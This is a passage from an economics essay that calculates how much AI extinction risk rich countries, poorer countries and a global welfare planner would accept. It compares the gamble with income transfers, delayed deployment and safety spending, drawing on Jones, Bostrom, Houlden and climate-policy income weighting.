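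One way to account for slow adoption is to delay AI growth in the calculation. Suppose the country on $8,000 takes the extinction risk today but grows at 2% for another ten years before AI raises its growth to 10%. At γ = 2, its cutoff falls from 27% to 20%. A 20-year delay, about as long as the internet took to reach lower-income countries, lowers it to 14%. Under log utility, the cutoff falls from 43% to 38% with a ten-year delay and 33% with a 20-year delay. AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies: middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. That is a good reason to expect a shorter delay, although reorganising an economy around AI is a much bigger change than using a chatbot.

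### Lost export income and money sent home

AI can also take away income that poor countries already have. Some countries have grown by selling call-centre work, data processing and software to richer ones, and AI is good at this kind of work. The World Bank finds that generative AI has already cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations where AI can easily replace workers. Hiring slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at purely local ones.

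These jobs are few, but they can contribute a lot to growth. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. If a country growing at 5% a year got the same share of its growth from these services and they stopped expanding, its growth rate would fall by almost one percentage point. AI would need to add that much growth elsewhere before the country gained anything. If AI lowered a country's growth overall, the country's cutoff would be zero, because AI would leave it poorer than it would otherwise be while also exposing it to a risk of extinction.

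AI could also change a country's income through its workers abroad. Money sent home by migrants was worth 47.9% of Tajikistan's GDP in 2024, and most of it came from Russia, which is more exposed to AI than Tajikistan is. When Murugan and colleagues include this dependence, Tajikistan's exposure score rises from 0.22 to 0.30. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, such payments are about a quarter of GDP and come mostly from the United States. Migrants' families would have less to spend if migrants lost work to AI, and more if AI raised migrants' wages, even if nobody at home used AI.

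However, some poorer countries earn income by selling the materials and parts that AI needs. Low- and middle-income countries provide about a third of world exports of AI-related goods, such as electronics and equipment for data centres. Among them, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand sell the most. Few of the poorest countries export these goods, so the income mainly goes to middle-income countries.

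### Who receives the gain within a country

GDP can rise without most people consuming more. A poor country that rents AI from American or Chinese companies sends part of the gain abroad. The IMF model doesn't include foreign ownership, so it leaves out profits that leave the country. Its projections also don't show how the gain is divided among households.

Within a country, AI tends to raise the incomes of people who own companies and machines relative to workers' incomes. The World Bank cites evidence from the European Union that each doubling of regional AI innovation could lower workers' share of income by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 52%. The effect is small so far, but it would be much larger if AI replaced most labour, as the models with very fast growth assume.

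Suppose everyone in the country starts on $8,000, but only one person in five gets the 10% growth and the others continue at 2%. The country's cutoff falls from 27% to 6.9% at γ = 2, and from 43% to 13% under log utility. The four in five who gain nothing should accept no risk. A government could share the gains through taxes and public services, so the analyst has to judge whether it would.

### The case for larger gains in poor countries

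The strongest reason to expect more of the growth to reach poor countries is that they lack experts. Training enough doctors, agricultural advisers and engineers takes decades, and AI could provide some of their knowledge at very low cost. Advice that adds little for an American with a good doctor could be worth a great deal to someone who has none. Murugan and colleagues cite evidence that AI helps less skilled people most. At a large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, with larger gains for newer and less skilled staff.

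Some results from poorer countries are promising. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each by changing their plans. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. The World Bank reports that AI tutoring has meaningfully improved learning in several countries.

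In a trial in Kenya, an AI business adviser helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. The weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones asked for more specific suggestions and used them better. AI trained on data from elsewhere can also give bad advice. In Nigeria, an AI tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical practice in rich countries.

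There is little evidence on whether these benefits add up to faster growth. Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. In the developing countries the World Bank surveyed, firms expect AI to raise their productivity by 11% over three years, compared with 7% in the United States, but these are only expectations. None of the trials comes close to showing that AI could raise a poor country's growth to 10% a year.

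The evidence on cheap expertise suggests that much of AI's benefit to poor countries may come from simple tools. A weather forecast or a tutoring program poses no extinction risk, and a country could use both even if nobody ever deployed more dangerous AI. Their benefits therefore belong in baseline growth, which makes the gamble on advanced AI less attractive. This evidence is a reason to spread existing AI, and it supports accepting extinction risk only if the benefits depend on the more dangerous kind.

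### Growth that would have happened anyway

Only the growth that AI adds can justify a risk. The baseline of 2% growth without AI suits a rich country, but many poorer countries grow faster because they can copy technology and methods from richer countries. The next table keeps growth with AI at 10% and varies the growth rate without AI for the country on $8,000.

| Baseline growth | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
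|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43% | 25% | 27% |
| 3% | 37% | 19% | 19% |
| 4% | 32% | 14% | 14% |
| 5% | 27% | 11% | 9.7% |

At γ = 2, a country that would grow at 5% without AI should accept little more than a third of the risk that a country growing at 2% should. This is partly because AI adds only 5 points to its growth instead of 8. But even if AI added 8 points and raised its growth to 13%, it should still accept a risk of at most 12%, because it would soon leave poverty without AI. Countries that are already catching up therefore have less reason to accept AI risk than equally poor countries that are growing slowly.

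Catch-up growth eventually slows. If a country's consumption grew 5% a year for 30 years and 2% a year after that, it would rise from $8,000 to about $35,000 before growth slowed. The cutoff for 10% AI growth at γ = 2 would then be 12%, not much higher than the 9.7% cutoff if 5% growth were permanent. Most of the gain for a country starting at $8,000 comes from early growth, so the baseline for the next two or three decades matters most.

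The estimates can now replace the original assumptions. Suppose advanced AI adds 8 percentage points to growth in rich countries and half of this reaches the country on $8,000, which would otherwise grow at 4%. With AI, it then grows at 8%. The last column also uses the range of values for a life-year from the Kenya and Ghana survey.

| γ | $40,000, growth from 2% to 10% | $8,000, growth from 2% to 10% | $8,000, growth from 4% to 8% | $8,000, growth from 4% to 8%, survey value of a life-year |
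|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 43% | 24% | 22–25% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 25% | 11% | 5–6% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 27% | 11% | 2–3% |

With the formula's own value for survival, the poorer country accepts less risk than the rich one at γ = 1, about the same at γ = 1.5, and more at γ = 2. With the survey's value, it accepts less risk at every γ in the table. The half share and the 4% baseline are rough guesses, and a country that got the full gain or had been stagnating would have a higher cutoff. Still, being poor doesn't by itself mean a country should accept more AI risk. That depends on how much AI would raise its people's consumption, and for many poor countries the increase may be too small.

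## Adding countries together: what a global planner would accept

Extinction would kill people in every country at once, so each country can't choose its own level of risk. A global planner has to set one limit for all 8 billion people by adding up everyone's utility with and without AI.

### Why the planner's cutoff is an average

Suppose a country has N people, and each has a total utility of W without AI and A with it. The country's own cutoff is k = 1 − W ÷ A, so W = (1 − k) × A. The planner's cutoff is

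1 − (sum of N × W) ÷ (sum of N × A),

where each sum runs over all countries. Replacing W with (1 − k) × A gives

planner's cutoff = (sum of k × N × A) ÷ (sum of N × A).

The planner's cutoff is an average of the countries' cutoffs, weighted by N × A, the total utility each country's people would have if the gamble paid off. The weights are these totals because extinction would take all of that utility away. The planner's cutoff therefore lies between the lowest and highest national cutoffs. If every country had the same cutoff, the planner's would be the same too, however unequal the countries' incomes.

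The totals below are for the example world at γ = 2, where AI raises growth from 2% to 10% everywhere. Group totals are in billions of units of utility.

| Group | People | Per person, without AI | Per person, with AI | Group total, without AI | Group total, with AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 billion | 325 | 341.7 | 325 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| $8,000 | 7 billion | 225 | 308.3 | 1,575 | 2,158.3 | 27% |
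| World | 8 billion | | | 1,900 | 2,500 | 24% |

The planner's cutoff is 1 − 1,900 ÷ 2,500 = 24%. This equals the average of the poorer group's 27% cutoff and the rich group's 4.9% cutoff, with weights of 86% and 14%. People on $8,000 get 97% of the gain in utility from AI but only 58% of the extra dollars in the first year.

Weighting the two cutoffs by population instead would give an average of 24.3%. The error is small here because a person on $8,000 would have almost as much utility with AI as a person on $40,000, but it grows when the two groups gain very different amounts.

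| γ | Rich countries | Poorer countries | Planner | Extra growth the poorer countries need for the planner to match the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 43% | 42% | 6.2 points |
| 1.2 | 20% | 30% | 29% | 3.4 points |
| 1.5 | 10% | 25% | 23% | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 27% | 24% | 0.4 points |

If AI raises growth equally everywhere, the planner accepts more risk than the rich countries would at every γ in the table. Her cutoff is modestly higher than theirs under log utility and almost five times theirs at γ = 2. As γ increases, her cutoff falls from 42% to about 23%, then rises once γ passes about 1.7, much as the poorer countries' cutoff does.

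The γ = 2 row needs the most caution, because the formula implies that people on $8,000 place an implausibly low value on their own survival. If they valued a life-year as highly as the people surveyed in Kenya and Ghana, their cutoff would be 5.4% to 7.0%. The planner's cutoff would then lie between 4.9% and 7.0% however she compared the utility of rich and poor people, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

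The formula does even worse at an income of $2,000. Suppose 700 million of the 7 billion people lived on that income, roughly low-income countries' share of the world's population. At γ = 2, the planner's cutoff would rise from 24% to 32%, because the formula rates those 700 million lives as worse than death and she would count ending them as a gain. An analyst who adds very poor countries to the total should first correct the value of survival there.

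### When the growth does not reach poor countries

The next table shows how the planner's cutoff changes if AI still raises growth to 10% in the rich countries but raises it less in the poorer ones.

| Growth with AI in poorer countries | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 23% | 24% |
| 6% | 29% | 18% | 19% |
| 4% | 20% | 13% | 14% |
| 3% | 14% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| 2% (no gain) | 8.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
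| *Rich countries' own cutoff* | *36%* | *10%* | *4.9%* |

If the poorer countries gain nothing, the planner accepts a much smaller risk than the rich countries would, because the planner also counts the seven billion people who live there and face the same danger. At γ = 2, the rich countries gain 16.7 billion units, while the world would lose 1,917 billion in an extinction. The highest risk the planner would accept is therefore 16.7 ÷ 1,917 = 0.9%.

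The planner and the rich countries have the same cutoff exactly when the poorer countries' own cutoff also equals the rich countries'. At γ = 2, this requires only 0.4 points of extra growth a year in the poorer countries, so even a small share of AI growth restores the usual ranking, in which the planner accepts more risk than the rich countries. Under log utility (γ = 1), it requires 6.2 points, more than three-quarters of what the rich countries get. The case for a more permissive planner is therefore fragile if γ is near 1 and fairly robust if γ is near 2, provided that the formula values poor people's survival correctly.

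AI could also lower growth in poorer countries, for example by replacing the services they export. At γ = 2, a fall in their growth from 2% to 1.92% a year would cancel the rich countries' entire gain, and the planner would refuse AI even if it carried no risk. For the same effect, growth would have to fall by 0.2 percentage points at γ = 1.5 and by 1.1 percentage points under log utility.

A more realistic case combines partial gains with faster baseline growth in the poorer countries, where growth rises from 4% to 8% while growth in the rich countries still rises from 2% to 10%. The planner's cutoff is then 26% at γ = 1, 11% at γ = 1.5 and 10% at γ = 2. This is lower than the rich countries' own cutoff at γ = 1, about the same at γ = 1.5 and twice as high at γ = 2. With the survey's value of a life-year, the planner's cutoff falls to 24–27%, 5–7% and 2–3%, which is below the rich countries'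 cutoff at every γ.

### A government that counts only its own people

A rich government that considers only its own citizens would accept a 4.9% risk at γ = 2 in every row of the last table. Its calculation leaves out both the growth that people abroad would gain and their deaths.

By the planner's standard, the government is too cautious or too reckless depending on where the growth goes. Suppose the risk is 10% and AI growth reaches everyone. The government refuses to deploy AI because each of its citizens would lose 17.5 units of expected utility, but the planner would deploy it because each person on $8,000 would gain 52.5. Now suppose the risk is 3% and the poorer countries gain nothing. The government deploys AI because each of its citizens gains 6.4 units. The planner would refuse because each person on $8,000 loses 6.8, and there are seven times as many of them.

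The second case matters more in practice, because rich countries contain many of the companies that build advanced AI and could act without asking anyone else. The companies may also judge the risk differently from their governments. In the SIEPR article, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### Income weights in climate policy

Climate economists have already had to decide how much weight a rich government should give people abroad when it estimates the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Most of this damage falls outside the United States, on people poorer than the typical American.

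*Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect of applying the income weights in the US government's since-withdrawn 2023 guidance, which use γ = 1.4, to this damage. A dollar of damage counts 2.6 times as much in a country with half the US median income, and nearly 5 times as much in a country with a third of it. Only about a tenth of the world's people have incomes above the US median, so almost all the weights are above 1.

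The weights raised the social cost of carbon almost eightfold. The unweighted figure in the model that Prest and colleagues used is $185 a tonne, close to the $190 that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2023. With weights, it ranges from about $400 to more than $1,300, depending on how much the analyst discounts the future. At γ = 2, the weights alone multiply the cost by more than 25.

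This calculation showed what the guidance would permit, and the weights were optional. Germany went further and used income weights in its official figure. Britain allows them in cost-benefit analysis.

Prest and colleagues describe three ways a government can treat people abroad. It can ignore them, count a dollar of theirs the same as a dollar at home, or weight their dollars by income. The same options apply to the AI calculation. At γ = 2, with growth of 10% everywhere, ignoring people abroad gives the rich government's cutoff of 4.9%. Counting all dollars equally, which accepts the present distribution of income, gives about 9%, and weighting dollars by income gives the planner's 24%.

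Counting poor people's marginal utility makes a rich government stricter on carbon emissions, because poor people suffer most of the damage. It could make a global planner more permissive about the AI gamble, because poor people might receive most of the benefit. If AI growth bypassed them, the gamble would be more like carbon emissions, since rich countries would collect the gain and poor countries would bear most of the harm.

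Prest and colleagues also show that the choice of reference income doesn't affect a decision. Using German income would make every country's weight smaller, but it would shrink costs and benefits by the same proportion. The AI cutoff doesn't depend on the reference income either, because multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leaves the cutoff unchanged. Prest and colleagues base their weights on national averages, as the example world does, and expect that weighting groups within countries would raise the social cost of carbon further.

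### Patience and growth without AI

The planner's results depend heavily on how she discounts the future. If births match deaths, the effective discount rate in Jones's model is her preference for earlier utility. Many economists argue that this preference should be close to zero because people born later matter as much as people born now. The British government's *Stern Review* of climate change used 0.1%. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's model, puts the rates that the US and British governments use at roughly 2 to 4%, and expects people who give great weight to the far future to choose less than 1%.

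The next table compares Jones's 2% with a rate of 0.2%.

| Group and discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, 2% | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Rich countries, 0.2% | 71% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Poorer countries, 2% | 43% | 25% | 27% |
| Poorer countries, 0.2% | 74% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Planner, 2% | 42% | 23% | 24% |
| Planner, 0.2% | 73% | 6.8% | 4.6% |

At γ = 2, a patient planner accepts less than a fifth of the risk that an impatient one does, for the same reason that a patient rich country accepts less. Patience lowers every cutoff, but the poorer countries' cutoff is still about five times the rich countries'. A planner with a 0.2% rate would accept almost the same risk at γ = 2 as a rich government with a 2% rate, though the planner's cutoff is low because she cares about the distant future and the government's because it ignores people abroad.

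Under log utility, patience raises the planner's cutoff, as it does a single country's. Growiec and Prettner call the discount rate a double-edged sword, because discounting shrinks both the loss from a future extinction and the benefits of growth. Analysts who disagree about whether γ is about 1 or about 2 will therefore also disagree about whether concern for future generations should raise or lower the cutoff.

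Faster growth without AI lowers the planner's cutoff at any γ. If the poorer countries would grow at 5% a year anyway and AI raised this to 10%, her cutoff would be 28% at γ = 1 (log utility), 11% at γ = 1.5 and 9% at γ = 2. She would accept less risk than the rich countries at γ = 1, about the same at γ = 1.5 and still almost twice as much at γ = 2.

### Priority for the worse-off

So far the planner has counted a unit of utility the same for everyone. Some philosophers think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, even if the gain is no larger. This view, called prioritarianism, goes beyond diminishing marginal utility. A prioritarian would give $100 to a poor person rather than a rich one even if both would benefit equally.

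*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the view to AI by asking when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive today count. In Bostrom's model, the main benefit is a longer life. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI could hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them 1,400 more years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

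He also allows for the quality of life, which makes his cutoff

1 − (quality now × years now) ÷ (quality with AI × years with AI).

This has the same form as the planner's formula, and it gives a higher cutoff to people whose lives are worse today. Suppose AI adds 20 years to a rich person's life and doubles its quality, so that her cutoff is 67%. A poor person whose life is now half as good as hers, and who would end up equally well off, has a cutoff of 83%.

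Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have "less to lose and more to gain". The old and the sick also have less time to wait for AI to become safer. Giving these groups priority therefore makes the best launch date earlier for the world as a whole.

In the example world, giving priority to the poor raises the planner's cutoff only slightly if everyone shares in the growth. If a unit of utility counted three times as much for people on $8,000, the planner's cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 24% to 26%. Even with unlimited priority, it could not exceed 27%, the cutoff for the people on $8,000 themselves. If the growth bypassed them, the same threefold priority would lower the planner's cutoff from 0.9% to 0.3%. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the worse-off receiving the benefits. He acknowledges that citizens of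 the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper.

Longer life could be a more equal benefit than growth if the medicines were cheap enough. Jones's model can show how much this matters. If AI halves the death rate and raises growth to 10% in rich countries, their cutoff is 29% when γ = 2.

| What the poorer countries receive | Planner's cutoff at γ = 2 |
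|---|---|
| Faster growth and longer lives | 44% |
| Longer lives only | 30% |
| Neither | 6.5% |

Longer lives alone would raise the planner's cutoff to the rich countries' level, even if poorer countries got no extra growth. But whether new treatments would reach those countries is as uncertain as whether the growth would.

Bostrom considers the objection that people in poor countries might prefer to wait because they are younger on average and so might have more years to lose. He replies that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and that the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in average remaining years but don't close it. The Covid-19 comparison above assumed the opposite, that the average person in a poor country has more years left. Bostrom gives no figures for average remaining years by country, so an analyst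 who relies on either claim should calculate them from population and mortality tables. The planner's totals here don't depend on which claim is right, because they assume the same death rate everywhere.

The result also depends on how the planner measures who is worse off. The planner might give priority to people who have lived the fewest years so far, or to people with the shortest expected total lifespan. Bostrom argues that in rich countries the second measure gives more weight to older people, who benefit from an early launch. He finds its effect unclear in poor countries, where many children die young. A third view holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. This view would favour waiting, especially in countries with many young people, because the young have the most to lose from a risky launch. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age seems less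 worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure.

### Objections to counting only welfare

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, but critics worry that people will use it to argue for one. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and uses people's wellbeing in place of their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a life of 1,000 years, though he offers no survey evidence.

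Commenters on LessWrong raised similar objections in a discussion that shares the paper's title, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the moral view settles the answer in advance, because almost any gamble will look worthwhile if only people alive now matter and only AI can give them very long lives. Others pointed out that people want their children to live and the world to continue, and that a count of life-years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this moral view is the whole truth, but that it is worth working out as one part of a more complex view. He added that governments already use a narrower basis for decisions, since voters care relatively little about people in other countries.

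The objection about preferences applies to the planner too, but the first objection doesn't apply in the same way, because Jones's model includes people born later. If the end of humanity were also a loss in itself, equal to the loss of everyone's utility, the planner's cutoff at γ = 2 would halve from 24% to 12%. The rich countries' cutoff would also halve if they felt the same way, so the planner would still accept about five times as much risk as they would.

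Another commenter objected that death may not be the worst outcome, because a few powerful people who controlled the AI might keep the gains and permanently dominate everyone else. A second commenter replied that machines that outperform people at everything remove the economic reason for servitude, but not cruelty or indifference. The planner's formula leaves out permanent domination because it assumes that everyone who survives is at least as well off as before. Including it would lower her cutoff, probably mostly because of the risk to people in poor countries, who would have the least say in how the AI was used.

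Häggström also demands consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the example world, seven people in eight live on $8,000, so they would decide the vote. At γ = 2, with growth of 10% everywhere, they would approve any risk below 27%, slightly above the planner's limit of 24%, because they would ignore the losses of the rich minority. If they got none of the growth, they would reject any risk, while the planner would still accept up to 0.9%. A vote would therefore strongly protect poor countries against a gamble that benefits only the rich, but it would not protect rich countries against one that mainly benefits the poor.

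## Comparing the gamble with transfers, delay and safety spending

A risk cutoff compares deploying AI now only with never deploying it. Even if an AI's risk is below the cutoff, another option may be better, so the planner has to calculate the expected utility of each option and pick the highest. The next table gives these utilities for the example world at γ = 2, with AI growth of 10% everywhere.

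| Option | Expected total utility, billions of units |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1,900 |
| No AI, rich countries give away 10% of their consumption | 1,956 |
| AI now, 20% extinction risk | 2,000 |
| No AI, everyone consumes the same amount | 2,133 |
| AI now, 10% extinction risk | 2,250 |
| AI after a one-year wait that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% | 2,255 |
| AI now, 10% extinction risk, everyone consumes the same amount | 2,320 |

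Building an AI with a 20% risk is better than doing nothing, since the risk is below the planner's cutoff of 24%. But it is worse than sharing the world's present consumption equally, which kills nobody.

### Giving money to poor countries

The planner accepts more risk than a rich country because a dollar adds more utility for the poor than for the rich, 25 times as much in the example world at γ = 2. Anyone who uses this difference to justify a risk of extinction should also want rich countries to send money to poor ones today.

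Suppose the rich group gives up 10% of its consumption every year. Its members then live on $36,000 each, and the 7 billion people in the poor group live on about $8,570 each. In the first year the rich lose 0.11 billion units of utility and the poor gain 2.33 billion, 21 times as much. At γ = 2, the first dollar of the transfer would be worth sending even if waste left only 4 cents of it for the poor. Under log utility, 20 cents would have to arrive.

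Transfers also lower the planner's cutoff, because they leave less poverty for AI growth to relieve.

| γ | Cutoff without transfers | Rich countries give 10% | Everyone consumes $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 41.5% | 40.8% |
| 1.5 | 23.3% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 22.4% | 17.2% |

Under log utility the transfers hardly matter, since the same percentage growth in consumption is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. At γ = 2 they matter more and also shrink the disagreement between rich and poor. With full equalisation, everyone has the same cutoff of 17%.

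These cutoffs assume that the transfers happen whether or not anyone deploys AI. If the planner had to choose between AI and the transfers, the highest acceptable risk would be 22% when the alternative is the 10% transfer and 15% when it is full equalisation. Giving away about a fifth of rich countries' consumption would do as much expected good as deploying AI with a 20% extinction risk.

The example world probably understates what transfers can do, because it measures consumption in dollars adjusted for local prices, and a dollar from a rich country buys considerably more in a poor one. Very large transfers would lose some of that advantage by pushing up local prices.

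Ending extreme poverty would cost far less than a tenth of rich countries' consumption. *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, a 2025 working paper by Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, estimates the cost of using cash payments to cut extreme poverty to 1% of the population when governments know only roughly who is poor. In 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poorest people, this would cost about $170 billion a year. Doing so worldwide would cost about 0.3% of global GDP.

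Rich governments are instead cutting aid. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain is reducing its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. In mid-2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected that total aid would fall by 9 to 17% that year, after a 9% fall in 2024.

A defender of the AI gamble can reply that rich countries will not transfer $4 trillion a year, which is 10% of their consumption in the example world. On this view, the possibility of such transfers is no reason to reject a gamble that someone might take. AI growth could also spread through trade and cheap software, without anyone in a rich country agreeing to a sacrifice.

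The reply is fair, but it also weakens the case for the planner's high cutoff. If rich countries will not give up a few tenths of a percent of their income to end extreme poverty, it is hard to be confident that they will share the profits of AI. The cutoff then depends entirely on growth that reaches poor countries through markets. And someone who finds the case for huge transfers absurd may do so because they doubt that a dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poor. Without that assumption, the planner loses much of the extra tolerance for risk.

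Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that explosive growth would make even very wasteful government transfers effective, because there would be so much more to share. The argument concerns transfers between AI owners and ordinary households within one economy. AI agents generated nearly all of the paper, and Chen says in a preface that its proposition about investors who block AI is wrong as written. The point about transfers is simple enough to check in the example world.

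If poorer countries get no AI growth of their own, the planner's cutoff at γ = 2 is 0.9%. It rises to 10% if the rich countries give away 5% of their consumption every year, with or without AI. This transfer is at first only $286 for each person on $8,000, but with AI it grows by 10% a year, and after about 42 years it equals everything those people earn for themselves. The rich countries' own cutoff stays close to 5%, because they consume so much that the last 5% adds little utility.

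Giving poor countries a small permanent share of AI growth would therefore strengthen the planner's case more than almost anything else. But rich countries would have to keep that promise for decades after deployment, when they already have the AI and poor countries have no obvious way to make them pay.

### Waiting a year

Rich countries could also deploy the same AI later, after more work on its safety. Waiting a year means losing a year of AI growth, so it is worthwhile only if the risk falls enough in the meantime.

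For a person on $40,000 at γ = 2, safe AI is worth 341.67 units if it starts now. If it starts in a year, she gets a year of ordinary life, worth 5.95 units. After that she gets the AI future from a slightly higher starting point, worth 341.83 units. Discounting that future by one year at 2% multiplies it by 0.98, which gives 335.06. Waiting is therefore worth

5.95 + 335.06 = 341.01 units,

which is 0.65 less than deploying now. A fall in extinction risk of one percentage point is worth 1% of 335.06, or 3.35 units, so the wait pays if it cuts the risk by 0.65 ÷ 3.35, or about 0.2 percentage points.

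A person on $8,000 loses much more from a delay. Deploying now is worth 308.33 units to her. Waiting is worth 2.03 for the year and 303.04 for what follows, which is 3.27 less, so the delay has to cut the risk by 1.1 points to make up for her loss. The planner, who adds up the losses of both groups, needs a cut of 1.0 point.

| γ | $40,000 | $8,000 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 points | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |
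| 1.5 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 0.2 points | 1.1 points | 1.0 point |

The table assumes a small starting risk. A larger starting risk makes waiting more attractive, since people get one more safe year before they face it. At a starting risk of 10%, the planner at γ = 2 needs the risk to fall by only 0.8 points to justify waiting.

People on $8,000 lose less from a delay if AI would benefit them less. If AI raised their growth from 4% to 8%, a delay would be worthwhile for them if it reduced the risk by 0.7 points. If AI added nothing to their growth, any reduction would be worth waiting for. Using the value of a life-year from the survey in Kenya and Ghana also lowers the reduction they need, from 1.1 points to between 0.2 and 0.3, about the same as in rich countries.

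How long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose it is 10% today and drops each year by a tenth of its level the year before. At γ = 2, with full growth for everyone, the planner would wait about three years, until the risk had fallen to 7%. People on $8,000 would wait a year and a half, and people on $40,000 would wait about 22 years, until the risk was 1%. If the risk dropped by only a twentieth each year, both the planner and the people on $8,000 would deploy at once.

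With a small starting risk and γ = 2, a two-year delay has to cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to satisfy the planner and by 0.4 to satisfy people in rich countries. Whether two years of safety work can do that is a question about AI research, not economics. But two years is well within the range of delays a planner might choose, and rich countries could want a much longer delay.

Tom Houlden extends Jones's first model, in which a planner decides how many years to run a dangerous AI. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI isn't running, where Jones keeps it flat, and spreads the extinction risk over the years in which the AI runs. With utility close to log, 10% growth under AI and a 1% annual risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In some cases the planner no longer starts the AI at all. At γ = 2, for example, 8 points of extra growth from one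 year of the AI are worth 2.0 units of utility to a person on $40,000, while a 1% chance of extinction reduces her expected utility by 3.25.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in the other cases are around 0.4%.

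He also let the planner choose the length of the pause, and his original post found that high curvature ruled out pausing altogether. In August 2025 he reported an error. His program had settled on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected program finds that a pause is best in cases where the original table showed none. The 22-year wait calculated above for rich countries at γ = 2 also suggests that high curvature doesn't rule out a pause.

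People could keep using existing AI during a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, while keeping current, safe applications available. That matters for poor countries, which may get much of the benefit of AI from simple tools such as weather forecasts and tutoring programs. If existing AI raised growth at an income of $8,000 from 2% to 3% during the pause, a one-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points, instead of 1.1.

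The strongest objection to waiting is that the world without advanced AI isn't safe either. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century. Together these are about 0.08% a year. If advanced AI would remove those dangers completely, each year of delay adds at most 0.08 percentage points of risk. This is small next to the planner's 1.0 point, but it is a large part of the 0.2 points that would satisfy rich countries. The 0.08 figure is probably too high, because Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1% over the century, and AI might make both dangers worse.

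A pause helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer and competitors pause as well. Bostrom, whose model favours early launches, still finds that a short pause just before full deployment is often best, but he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

### How much to spend on safety

Spending on safety can reduce the risk without stopping growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks what share of its income the United States should spend on making it safer.

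In his model people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years. At the end of it they face one extinction risk, which is smaller the more they have spent. The best split satisfies

safety share ÷ consumption share = effectiveness × risk × value of a life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of an American life is about 180 times a year's consumption, based on a VSL of $10 million and annual consumption of $56,000. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is at least 0.01, the country should, by this rough estimate, spend at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, of its income on safety.

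The full model also needs guesses about how much of the risk can be removed by spending and how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that unlimited spending would remove half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. With γ = 2, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

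| Change to one assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

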